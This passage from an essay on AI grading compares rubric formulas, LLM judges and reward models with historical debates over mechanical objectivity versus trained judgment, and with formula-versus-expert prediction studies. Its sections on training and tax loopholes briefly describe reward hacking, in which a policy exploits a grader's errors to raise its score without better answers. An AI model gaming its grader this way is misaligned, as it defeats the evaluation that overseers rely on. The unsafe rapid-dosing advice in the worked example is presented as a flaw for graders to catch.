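# What kind of objectivity AI graders should aim for: fixed procedures or calibrated judgment

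## How AI output is graded, and where rules and judgment enter

A grader is anything that scores or ranks the output of an AI system: a person, a program, a language model, or a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score answers. Human grading is slow and expensive, and language models now do most grading. Historians of science distinguish two ideals of objectivity. Mechanical objectivity removes the observer's interpretation by following rules or using machines, while trained judgment relies on interpretation that people can teach, practise and test. Each way of grading AI leans towards one of these ideals. A fixed procedure applies the same criteria and arithmetic to every case, while calibrated judgment is judgment that someone has compared with known answers and corrected where it was wrong. The question is when a fixed procedure gives better oversight than calibrated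 judgment.

### One answer, four graders

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) published a set of training data with reference answers in *Rubrics as Rewards*. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kilograms and has severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. In the reference answer, his base deficit (40) is multiplied by his weight and by 0.3 to give 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the recommended dose for those four hours is only about 150 mEq, because rapid correction can do harm.

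Suppose a model shows the multiplication, recommends 150 mEq over four hours without explaining why it starts so low, and adds that the other 630 mEq can follow immediately afterward.

The simplest grader is exact match, a program that compares the final figure with an answer key. Both are 150, so it awards full marks despite the dangerous last sentence. It would give no marks to "three 50 mEq ampoules", although the dose is the same. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, describes the same trade-off for all code-based graders, which are fast, cheap and reproducible but fail when a valid answer takes a form that nobody foresaw.

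A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria, each of which the answer meets or fails. The one that accompanies the bicarbonate question has seven. The right formula and the right dose carry 5 points each, a reason for the partial correction carries 4, and so on down to a pitfall of −1 for leaving out the risks of overcorrection. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the list from the reference answer. An LLM judge (a large language model with a prompt to score or compare outputs) then reads the reply against the criteria one at a time, and a formula turns the marks into a score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this one:

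score = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ (sum of all absolute weights)

A shorter rubric might have three lines: +5 for the right dose, +3 for explaining the partial correction, and −2 for advice that would correct the acidosis too fast. The reply gives the right dose but doesn't explain the partial correction, and it includes the penalized advice. Avoiding that advice would have earned 2 points, so the reply gets 5 of 10 possible points and scores 0.5. If it had stopped after the dose, it would have scored 7 out of 10.

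Other rubrics subtract the fault's weight from the points earned, divide by the positive weights alone, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) treats this as the standard form. Under this formula, the same reply scores (5 − 2) ÷ 8, or 0.375. A blank reply scores 0, compared with 0.2 under the first formula, which gives credit for avoiding the fault.

An LLM judge can also make a comparative judgment without a list, by reading the question and two replies and naming the better one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models. The prompt instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the replies, and to explain itself briefly before it picks a winner or declares a tie.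 It gives the criteria no weights. The example reply ought to lose to one that recommends 150 mEq and warns against going faster, and to beat one that recommends all 780 mEq at once, but neither verdict would show whether it is safe to give to a doctor. Some LLM judges instead make a holistic judgment, giving a single answer one overall score, often from 1 to 10, without using a formula.

The fourth grader, the reward model, is usually a language model with an extra layer that puts out one number. People, or other models, first choose the better of two answers many thousands of times. Training then pushes the number for each chosen answer above the number for the rejected one. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r stands for the reward:

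probability that A is preferred to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the example reply gets a reward of 1.2 and a more careful one gets 2.2, the difference is 1, and the formula predicts that people will prefer the careful reply 73 percent of the time. Adding 100 to both rewards would not change that prediction. A reward of 1.2 therefore means little by itself, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A doctor also has no list of criteria to consult to see why the reply got 1.2.

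### What the scores are for

The most familiar use of grades is comparing models. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, physicians approve a rubric for each case, an LLM judge marks every criterion, and the model's score is its average over all cases. Pairwise verdicts can also be used to compare models, since the Bradley–Terry formula can give each model a strength that best accounts for its wins and losses.

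During training, the model (called the policy) writes several answers to a question, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal and colleagues had their policy write 16 answers to each question and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. A grader's mistakes do more harm here than in a ranking, because the policy can learn to exploit them, raising its score while the quality of its answers stays flat or falls (reward hacking). Developers also use graders to select training data. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering synthetic data among the main uses of LLM judges, along with model comparison and training rewards.

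Scores also inform release decisions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a document describing the model's tests, reports that LLM judges checked whether the model's replies broke the company's content policies. People then decide how to act on such scores. Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a large increase in its capabilities, and instead offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

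### Three steps, each open to a rule or a judgment

Grading an answer involves choosing criteria, checking the answer against them, and combining the resulting marks. Each step can follow a rule or rely on judgment, and the common types of grader differ in which steps they leave to judgment.

| Grader | Choosing the criteria | Reading the output | Combining the marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rule (the answer key) | Rule (comparison of text) | Nothing to combine |
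| Rubric with LLM judge and formula | Rule (the written list) | Judgment | Rule (the formula) |
| Rubric with LLM judge giving one overall mark | Rule (the written list) | Judgment | Judgment |
| LLM judge comparing two answers | Judgment, under broad headings | Judgment | Judgment |
| Reward model | Past judgments, frozen by training | The same | The same |

Reward models are hard to classify as either rules or judgment. They score outputs mechanically, but the standard they apply is a compressed record of many people's preferences.

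Grading with a rubric and an LLM judge looks more like a fixed procedure than it is. The rubric fixes the criteria and a formula combines the scores, but the judge still has to decide whether a reply meets each criterion. One line of the full bicarbonate rubric, worth 3 points, requires the answer to use the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide and bicarbonate values together. The example reply used only the weight. A strict judge fails it on that line, and the reply gets 13 of 23 points, or 0.57. A lenient judge using the same rubric and formula passes it on that line, which raises the score to 0.70.

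Such differences are common. Mahmoud and colleagues gave several LLM judges the same medical answers and rubrics, and compared their marks with the majority vote of three stronger models. GPT-5 agreed with the majority on 92.6 percent of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 82.9 percent, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on 61.9 percent. Almost all of Qwen's disagreements were on criteria that it passed and the majority failed. The three stronger models are themselves LLM judges, so these figures measure how much the judges' readings differ but not which reading is correct.

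The two fixed steps also contain judgment, which somebody exercised earlier. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of. Without the line on overcorrection, the reply would lose no points for the 630 mEq that follow "straight afterwards". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists rubric designers, preference data, correlations among the criteria and adjustment during training as sources of the weights. It also describes a complication for judges that give each criterion a graded score instead of a yes or no. Even if such a judge always scores a met criterion above an unmet one, the gap may be wider for one criterion than for another, in which case two criteria with equal weights do not count equally.

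When Gunjal and colleagues trained their models, they replaced the numerical weights with labels worth 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With those values, the strict judge's marks give a score of 0.51 instead of 0.57. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10. The designer then doesn't have to tune weights, but the score no longer comes from a fixed formula.

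A larger choice is whether to add up the marks at all. In a weighted sum, credit for one thing makes up for failure at another, so the example reply keeps its 5 points for the dose despite advice that could injure the patient. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping the criteria and counting a group only if the answer satisfies everything in it. If the right dose and the absence of dangerous advice are in one group, the reply that scored 0.5 on the short rubric scores 0. Both methods are fixed rules applied to the same marks from the judge. A developer who wants a fixed procedure still has to choose one, and that choice can matter more than having a better judge.

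### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how consistently repeated gradings, or different graders, give the same result. Validity is how well a score measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences, where random error reduces reliability and systematic error, or bias, reduces validity. Exact match on the bicarbonate question is perfectly reliable because it always gives the example reply full marks, but it is not a valid measure of safe medical advice because full marks are the wrong score for that reply's safety.

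LLM judges can fail in the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested judges by repeating the same comparisons and by swapping the order of the two answers. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, repeated its verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest reliability above 0.95. But it also favoured one of the two positions about 69 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if order had no effect. High reliability is therefore necessary, but it is only weak evidence that a judge's verdicts are valid.

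Validity is harder to establish because there is seldom an independent measure of quality to compare the score with. In practice, researchers compare the grader's scores with human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human ratings may themselves be a poor standard, and that studies do not ask the human raters and the grader the same question. They looked at three studies that used the same well-known set of human ratings of summaries, and only one gave its LLM judge the definition of "fluency" that the human raters had used.

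Even with a good human standard, the plain percentage of agreement misleads. Two graders who each pass about 82 percent of answers, and who do so at random, will still agree on about 70 percent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders agree on 80 percent of answers where chance alone gives 70 percent, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. Their agreement is a third of the way from chance to perfect, a weaker result than the 80 percent suggests. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three LLM judges with a human consensus on how chatbots reply to users who show signs of psychosis. Kappa ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 depending on the judge, and fell as low as 0.34 on single criteria.

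Kappa can be low even when graders usually agree, if nearly every answer gets the same label, as often happens in safety tests. If two graders each mark 95 percent of replies as safe, they would agree 90.5 percent of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 92 percent yields a kappa of only 0.16. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures.

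Basic kappa handles two graders and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha extends it to any number of graders and to ordered scales. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. On a five-point scale, it can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

Rank correlation measures how closely two graders agree on the order of the answers, ignoring the size of the scores. Kendall's tau, one common version, is the share of answer pairs that the graders order the same way minus the share they order differently, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Four answers make six pairs, so if the graders agree on five of them, tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. Spearman's version is the correlation between the two graders' ranks.

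The right measure of agreement between a grader and experts depends on how the scores will be used. A grader that scores every answer one point too high has a perfect rank correlation with the experts but may never give the same score as they do. This error is harmless when choosing the better of two models, but a developer who releases any model that scores above 7 would release some that the experts score only slightly above 6.

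## What the history of science shows about rules and trained judgment

The terms mechanical objectivity and trained judgment come from the historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison. *The Image of Objectivity* (1992) traced the rise of mechanical objectivity through scientific atlases, and their book *Objectivity* (2007) extended the account. These atlases are large illustrated volumes of skeletons, flowers, X-rays or particle tracks that teach members of a field what to look for. An atlas maker faces much the same problem as the designer of a grader. Specimens vary endlessly, and the maker has to set a standard that other people will apply to specimens the maker never saw.

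### Three ways to draw a specimen

In 1747 Bernhard Albinus, an anatomist at Leiden, published engravings of a human skeleton. He checked the position of the bones against a thin man who stood naked beside them, and set up two grids so that the artist could copy the skeleton square by square. But he also had the artist correct whatever was "less perfect", so the engravings show a skeleton that no actual person had. Goethe similarly looked for an archetype of the plant that no single plant embodied. Daston and Galison call this ideal truth-to-nature.

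Truth-to-nature kept accidental flaws out of the standard picture, since a cracked rib or a leaf chewed by caterpillars teaches a student little about ribs or leaves in general. One drawback became clear as the number of scientists grew. Galison notes in *Algorists Dream of Objectivity* that scientists idealized their objects in different and sometimes contradictory ways. Readers of a corrected picture also can't separate what its maker saw from what its maker believed.

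From about the 1830s, more and more scientists took pride in altering images as little as possible. This practice, called mechanical objectivity, guarded against the scientist's own theories and wishes. In the 1850s the Leipzig physiologist Otto Funke drew crystals exactly as they looked through a microscope, including a yellow discoloration that he knew came from the lens. Erwin Christeller, who published an atlas of healthy and diseased organs in 1927, removed dust and crack lines from the pictures but left the ragged edges of the tissue. He also advised scientists to have technicians make the images as mechanically as possible.

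A dispute between Camillo Golgi and Santiago Ramón y Cajal, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1906, shows why that mattered. *Scientific Forms of Sight* (Galison, 2014) recounts that Golgi, who believed the brain was a single connected net, showed "semi-schematic" images that he had simplified in line with that belief. Cajal, who thought the brain consisted of almost independent neurons, was so angry that he could hardly stay in his seat. If a scientist adjusts a drawing to fit a theory, nobody can use the drawing to test the theory.

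Mechanical objectivity made scientific images less accurate and less useful. Christeller admitted that drawings had many advantages over photographs, but he preferred photographs because they were better as proof. Early photographs were often blurred and always black and white, and medical students could not learn from them as well as they had from an artist's coloured picture of a dissection.

X-rays still required judgment. Moving the X-ray tube, the plate or the patient changed the picture, and surgeons who feared malpractice suits complained that an operator could make a deformity look worse than it was. One New York doctor wanted sworn witnesses to testify to the exact placement of the equipment. Other judgments moved to the reader. Rudolf Grashey's atlas of normal X-rays, first published in 1905, included striking but healthy variants and left doctors to decide whether a new patient's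 bones fell within the normal range. Rubric grading likewise moves judgment to the rubric's writer and to the judge.

In the twentieth century, some atlas makers began using judgment in their images again. By the 1960s, the radiologists Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer, who made an atlas of the skull, argued that an untouched image could mislead because a critical lesion might be invisible against its surroundings, so they used their judgment to make the lesion visible. Unlike Albinus, they wanted to show the real features of particular skulls rather than a perfect one. Trained judgment of this kind guards against artefacts (false features that the instrument creates) and against losing what matters in a mass of detail. But readers lose the raw record and have to trust that the expert emphasized the right things.

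### Where trained readers did better than rules

Galison's essay on algorists, people who distrust any human judgment in science, lists four fields in which trained readers did better than rules from the 1930s onward. One was the classification of stars by their spectra, the patterns of light they give off. Trained observers sorted spectra more accurately and more replicably than any purely rule-based procedure. The greater replicability is more surprising, because replicability is the usual argument for having rules.

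By the late 1940s doctors were learning to tell different kinds of seizure apart by eye from electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity. Early attempts to do this by analysing the frequencies in the signal could not match them. A 1941 atlas of these recordings, quoted by Daston and Galison, promised to train the reader's eye to see at a glance what had taken others many hours to find. The atlas also recommended numerical indices wherever possible, but said that nobody could be competent without a "seeing eye".

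Robert Howard and colleagues said that solar magnetograms, which map the magnetic field across the sun, would be too distorted to use if the instruments' output were left unedited. They openly called for a certain "subjectivity" to separate real magnetic features from artefacts. A rule that accepted everything the instruments recorded would have been consistent, but it would also have reproduced their errors.

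The last case is the tracks that subatomic particles leave in photographs. Physicists found that they could not program a computer to sort certain kinds of track. In the foreword to a 1952 atlas of tracks, Patrick Blackett explained that studying many examples helps a reader spot new types of event, because only someone who can recognize every known type will notice an unknown one. A checklist lacks this advantage. A well-trained doctor, for example, might notice a danger in the bicarbonate answer that the rubric's writer had missed.

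Galison stresses that this skill could be taught, unlike the genius that people had credited to Goethe. A doctor could take a course in reading electroencephalograms. This matters for oversight because an examiner can test a teachable skill in a way that was not possible with Albinus's sense of the perfect skeleton. The examiner can have students read the same recordings separately, then compare their answers with one another and with a diagnosis that doctors have confirmed by other means.

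The four cases are good evidence that a rule can be both less accurate and less repeatable than a trained person, but not of how often this happens. Galison gives no error rates and chose the cases to illustrate a change of ideal. He also compares the experts with the procedures and computers of their own time, and we can infer little about what programs can sort now from one that could not sort particle tracks in 1950.

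The review of *Objectivity* in American Scientist (2008) also points to limits in the three-part history. It notes that field guides still print composite birds and plants, much as truth-to-nature required. Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics, used the camera for this older ideal by combining photographs of many criminals into one criminal "type". The review adds that a history built on images leaves out other routes to objectivity, above all statistics, which other historians consider just as important. Daston and Galison also describe a fourth ideal, structural objectivity, whose followers gave up images and looked for objectivity in logical and mathematical relations.

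The dates overlap too. Golgi was still idealizing in 1906, and Christeller's defence of torn edges came only a few years before the first successes of trained judgment. Galison accepts much of this in a chapter of *Objectivity in Science* (Padovani, Richardson and Tsou, 2015), where he calls the three-part scheme an oversimplification and says that mechanical objectivity supplemented truth-to-nature without eliminating it. If the ideals coexist, the fact that trained judgment came last in the atlases is no reason to think it the best of the three, or to expect AI grading to move from rubrics to judgment in the same way.

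### Why institutions adopt rules

Daston and Galison associate each ideal with a view of what a good scientist is like. Theodore Porter, a historian at the University of California, Los Angeles, looks instead at the pressure that outsiders put on experts. *Trust in Numbers* (1995) presents the argument at length. In a shorter version, *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter calls the insistence on impersonal rules a response to distrust, both within a discipline and in the society around it. On this account, an institution can have good reason to adopt a rule even if its experts' judgment is at least as accurate.

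Porter's main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. According to Porter's *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, and it had little need to standardize its methods. A 1936 law then required it to find that the benefits of any flood-control project exceeded the costs. As spending on water projects grew, opposition grew too. Electricity companies objected to competition from public dams, and railroads objected to canals. At congressional hearings, their representatives made the Corps explain its sampling, its forecasts of freight and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they made it hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

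The Corps, which was responsible for flood control, had its worst fight with the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice was supposed to depend on whether the project brought more benefit through irrigation or through flood control, but the agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory answers. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. Officials concluded that only uniform methods could prevent another such fight. In Porter's account, they wanted uniform methods in order to settle disputes, and their reason did not depend on proof that a common method would forecast benefits better.

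In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants made a similar argument. They said that the numbers in a company's accounts were often misleading by themselves, and that the public would do better to rely on professional interpretation. Regulators, who feared that investors would lose confidence, pressed for standard categories and won. Porter agrees with the accountants that even legal accounts can mislead. He also imagines a tax system in which experts decide what each citizen owes. The experts might do a better job than the tax code, but people would soon suspect them of abusing their power.

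People who trust one another can manage with fewer rules. Jerome Ravetz's review of Porter's *Trust in Numbers*, *In Numbers We Trust* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), points to the book's last chapter, on high-energy physicists. They rely less on formal procedure than on knowing in detail how far they can believe each colleague. Victorian actuaries also persuaded the British government to rely on their skill and private understandings instead of published standards. Ravetz sees the weakness of that style in Britain's later epidemic of mad cow disease, when a complacent government failed even to set up a database of affected cattle.

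Porter's argument separates two easily confused reasons for using a rubric, which are to make scores valid and to limit the discretion of whoever produces them. A developer's engineers may trust an LLM judge's overall impressions when choosing between two versions of a model, because they know the judge's habits and can look at the answers themselves. A regulator who has to rely on the developer's safety scores has neither advantage, and has reason to suspect that the developer wants a pass. A fixed rubric helps the regulator by limiting the developer's freedom to adjust the standard after seeing the results, but this does not make the rubric valid.

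The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* also notes that standard procedures work less easily when their subjects differ from one another, and that evidence-based rules in medicine, education and social policy often respond poorly to local conditions. Answers to open-ended questions vary at least as much as patients do, so a rubric written for a whole class of questions may also fit some answers poorly. Writing a rubric for each question, as Gunjal and colleagues did, reduces that risk but requires the rubric writers to make many more decisions.

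### Eight senses of objectivity

If people value rules and trained readers for different reasons, "objective" may mean more than one thing. *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2013) distinguishes eight senses of the word, all of which come in degrees and can be checked in practice. In the table below, the first two senses concern interactions with the world, the next three an individual's reasoning, and the last three a group's procedures. The final column applies each sense to graders.

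| Sense | What makes a result objective | What it would mean for a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable | People can use the result as a tool, and it works reliably | Models chosen by their scores do better in real use |
| Convergent | Independent methods reach the same result | Rubric scores, paired comparisons and real outcomes favour the same model |
| Detached | Wishes do not take the place of evidence | Nobody's hopes for a model affect its score |
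| Value-free | No values enter the reasoning | Out of reach, since criteria and weights express values |
| Value-neutral | The reasoning takes a balanced position among disputed values | The criteria give fair weight to reasonable opposing views |
| Procedural | The result is the same whoever carries out the procedure | Exact match has this fully, a rubric with an LLM judge only partly |
| Concordant | Competent observers agree without discussion | Graders who work separately give the same verdict |
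| Interactive | Agreement comes out of open argument | Graders challenge one another's verdicts before settling on one |

Douglas rejects the value-free sense of objectivity even as an ideal, because hiding a value judgment only makes it harder for others to examine. A fixed procedure still contains value judgments, because someone has to choose which inputs count and where the thresholds lie, and everyone who follows the procedure applies those choices. The weights in the bicarbonate rubric, for example, reflect a judgment about how much a warning matters compared with the right dose.

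Claims about AI graders most often concern procedural, concordant and convergent objectivity, and a grader can have one without the others. Douglas's example of procedural objectivity is a multiple-choice test, which gets the same score from anyone who has the key, even if the key is wrong. Concordant objectivity requires separate judgments to agree, as when several doctors each read the bicarbonate answer independently and all call it unsafe, though they may share a mistaken belief from medical school. Convergent objectivity requires different kinds of evidence to support the same conclusion. A single researcher can achieve it, for example by showing that rubric scores agree with the results of a clinical trial.

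Douglas argues that agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it without a strict procedure, because they had more opportunities to disagree. A very detailed rubric should make AI graders agree more often, but their agreement then reflects the clarity of the instructions more and the quality of the answer less. Agreement between two graders given only a general question is better evidence of that quality, provided that they do not share the same bias.

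Convergence has a similar problem when the methods aren't independent. If one source of error affects them all, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Gunjal and colleagues, for example, used OpenAI models both to write rubrics and to mark answers. If both models had the same fact wrong, the error could enter the rubric and go unnoticed in the marking. A panel of LLM judges can have the same weakness if its members learned from much the same text. A doctor's judgment, or a measurement of what happened to patients, would be a more independent check than another language model.

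### How far the comparison with AI graders holds

Christin's *From daguerreotypes to algorithms* (2016) already applies Daston and Galison's three ideals to software, using them to examine claims about the objectivity of machines and of human experts. Christin argues that debates about algorithms tend to focus on the age of big data and would benefit from a longer historical view. The comparison helps show what each side in such a debate values, but it is less good at describing an LLM judge, which combines features that the atlas makers knew only separately.

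Nineteenth-century scientists liked machines partly because, as Daston and Galison write, machines were ignorant of theory and incapable of judgment. Douglas's analysis shows that this mechanical objectivity combined three separate senses of objectivity, the procedural, detached and convergent. Scientists had little reason to separate repeatability from the exclusion of opinion, because a camera gave repeatable pictures and kept the scientist's opinions out of them at the same time.

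An LLM judge is a machine that can return the same verdict every time, but it reaches that verdict by interpreting the answer and need not follow any rule that a person has written down. The small Qwen model that Norman and colleagues tested repeated its verdicts almost perfectly while favouring answers in one position. A camera's repeatability gave some assurance that nobody had interpreted the scene, but an LLM judge's repeatability shows only that the same interpretation, or the same bias, has occurred again.

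The repeatability also applies only to one particular model. Replacing the judge can change many of the marks, as it did in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. Someone who calls an LLM judge "consistent" may therefore mean that it gives the same marks each time, that it gives the same marks as other judges, or that it applies a stated rule. Only the last would make it mechanical in Funke's or Christeller's sense.

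An LLM judge is not much like a trained radiologist either. A radiologist who reports a tumour may later learn what the surgeon found and can correct the next reading accordingly. Radiologists of Grashey's generation could also X-ray a skeleton with metal tags on its parts to learn how the process distorted bones whose real positions they knew. A typical LLM judge is trained on text and people's preferences. Its training text may include a great deal about patients who received 780 mEq of bicarbonate too quickly, but nobody has tested its own verdicts against what happened to such patients.

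Astronomers found a way to partly correct for observers who were untrained or who differed from one another. To time a star's passage, an observer pressed a button when the star crossed a wire in the telescope, and some people habitually pressed early and others late. Each person's error was roughly constant, so astronomers could measure it and subtract it. They called this correction the personal equation, and it is an early form of calibrated judgment. A developer can correct an LLM judge's scores the same way if, for example, the judge always scores answers one point too high. Subtracting a constant will not help if the judge overrates only confident answers, or only answers on subjects it handles poorly.

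The atlases also leave out a difficulty in training, where the policy changes in ways that raise its scores, while a snowflake does not change shape to suit its photographer. Porter's description of tax law is a closer parallel. Accountants search for loopholes, the authorities write new regulations to close them, and the accountants then search the new regulations for loopholes. Judgment is no sure protection, since a policy can also learn what impresses a judge. But the tax case shows that a rule that works well when people have no interest in evading it may work badly when they do.

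Secrecy is another problem. Galison asks what happens when a proprietary algorithm leads to a ten-year prison sentence for one person and a five-year sentence for another who committed the same crime. The defence may be unable to examine the algorithm, and an apparently neutral input such as an address may serve as a proxy for race. Physicists had a milder version of this problem just after the Second World War, when Kodak and Ilford made film that recorded the tracks of elementary particles but kept its composition secret. As a result, the physicists could never be fully confident that they understood the processes they were studying.

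The warning applies to both fixed procedures and judgment. Porter's rules had an advantage over experts because opponents could inspect and attack the rules. A secret rubric loses that advantage, even if it treats every model identically. If an LLM judge applies the rubric, publishing it solves only part of the problem. Outsiders can then argue about the criteria and weights, but they also need access to the judge so they can test how it applies them to answers of their own.

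Galison wrote the essay partly to argue against the psychologists William Grove and Paul Meehl, who treated mechanical prediction as the essence of science. The atlases support his reply that mechanical objectivity is one scientific virtue among several, but they don't support treating trained judgment as the whole of objectivity either. They also can't show which kind of grader makes fewer mistakes today, because that requires counting both kinds' errors on the same cases. Grove and Meehl did base their argument on studies that compared the accuracy of formulas and experts.

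## Studies of human experts against formulas

The evidence for formulas begins in the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois parole board to predict which prisoners would offend again after release. Burgess listed 21 facts about each man, including his age, his offence, his criminal record and whether he had ever held a job. A favourable fact scored 1, an unfavourable one scored 0, and the man's score was the total. In AI grading, this would be called a rubric with equal weights.

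### Burgess's count and the prison psychiatrists

The totals separated the men well. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) recounts that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists had also sorted the men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, one psychiatrist was right 85 percent of the time and another 80 percent. When they expected a violation, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time. Burgess's count, with a cutoff of ten favourable factors, was right 86 percent of the time when it predicted success and 51 percent when it predicted a violation.

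Other accounts give different figures. The psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, as quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the count's accuracy at 76 percent for successes and 69 percent for failures. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) also says that the psychiatrists did slightly better than the count on successes and much worse on failures. It puts the sample at 3,000 men, 1,000 from each of three prisons, and mentions three psychiatrists. In every version the count did at least as well as the psychiatrists on failures. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists left many undecided, so their percentages leave out the cases they found hardest.

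The count may have had an advantage of its own. In *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction* (1936), Burgess explains that the method starts by checking which facts go with violations in a large number of past cases. A formula can look more accurate than it is if its author tests it on those same cases. Grove and Meehl think this hardly mattered here, because the sample was large and Burgess did not adjust any weights to fit it.

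Illinois began using such tables in 1933. The one at Joliet prison sorted men into nine groups, with parole violation rates from 1.5 to 76 percent. Burgess told prison officials that the tables were one way to win over a public that distrusted parole, which fits Porter's account of why institutions adopt numbers. But accuracy did not make the choice of facts neutral. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) traces the crime-prediction formulas of the 1920s to the 1950s to the ideas and institutions of eugenics.

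### Meehl's question and the studies that followed

In his book, Meehl turned the parole result into a general question. If an expert and a formula have the same information about a decision with a few possible outcomes, which predicts the outcome more accurately? Meehl distinguished collecting information from combining it, so a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression of a patient, as long as someone records it as a number and a rule combines it with the other information.

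In 1941, for example, Wittman tested a 30-item scale for predicting how people with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items required interpretation, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and the weights came from a reading of earlier studies. Grove and Meehl report that the scale correctly predicted the outcome for 90 percent of the patients who went into remission, while the hospital's psychiatrists did so for 52 percent. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85 and 49 percent.

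Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, comes even closer to rubric grading. Pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features and on overall severity. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reports that the overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula combining the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly. The pathologists had identified useful information in the slides but failed to combine it well into an overall rating.

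Meehl found about 20 such comparisons by 1954, and the formula did at least as well in essentially all of them. The largest later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary of the same review, a clear win means a gap about as large as that between 50 and 60 percent correct. By that standard, formulas won 64 studies, experts won 8, and 64 were roughly level. The 8 studies that experts won had no field or type of expert in common, and training and experience made little difference. Recht also reports a 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which 52 percent of 48 comparisons favoured the formula, 38 percent were about level and 10 percent favoured the expert.

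These tallies show that formulas rarely lose to experts, which is weaker than showing that they usually win. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl estimated that a hospital case conference cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. In AI grading, cost can favour overall judgment instead, because an LLM judge that checks a rubric one criterion at a time may cost more to run than one that gives a single verdict.

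Most of the studies also gave the experts more information than the formula had, and none gave them less. This makes the formulas' wins more convincing and the experts' few wins hard to interpret. In one medical study that Dawes and colleagues describe, a doctor predicted what would happen to critically ill patients better than a scoring system did, but the doctor had examined the patients, while the system used only recorded measurements. A later version of the system did better than doctors' judgment.

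The review closest to grading concerns hiring and admissions, where experts have to combine tests, interviews and records into one judgment of a person. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what later happened, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

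| Outcome | Formula | Expert's overall judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grade point average | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

For job performance, the formula's correlation is more than 1.5 times the experts', even though the experts knew the jobs and organizations and often had extra information. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for formulas that fit their original sample too closely, the formula's advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but the experts did not do better on any.

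### What consistency and simple addition achieve

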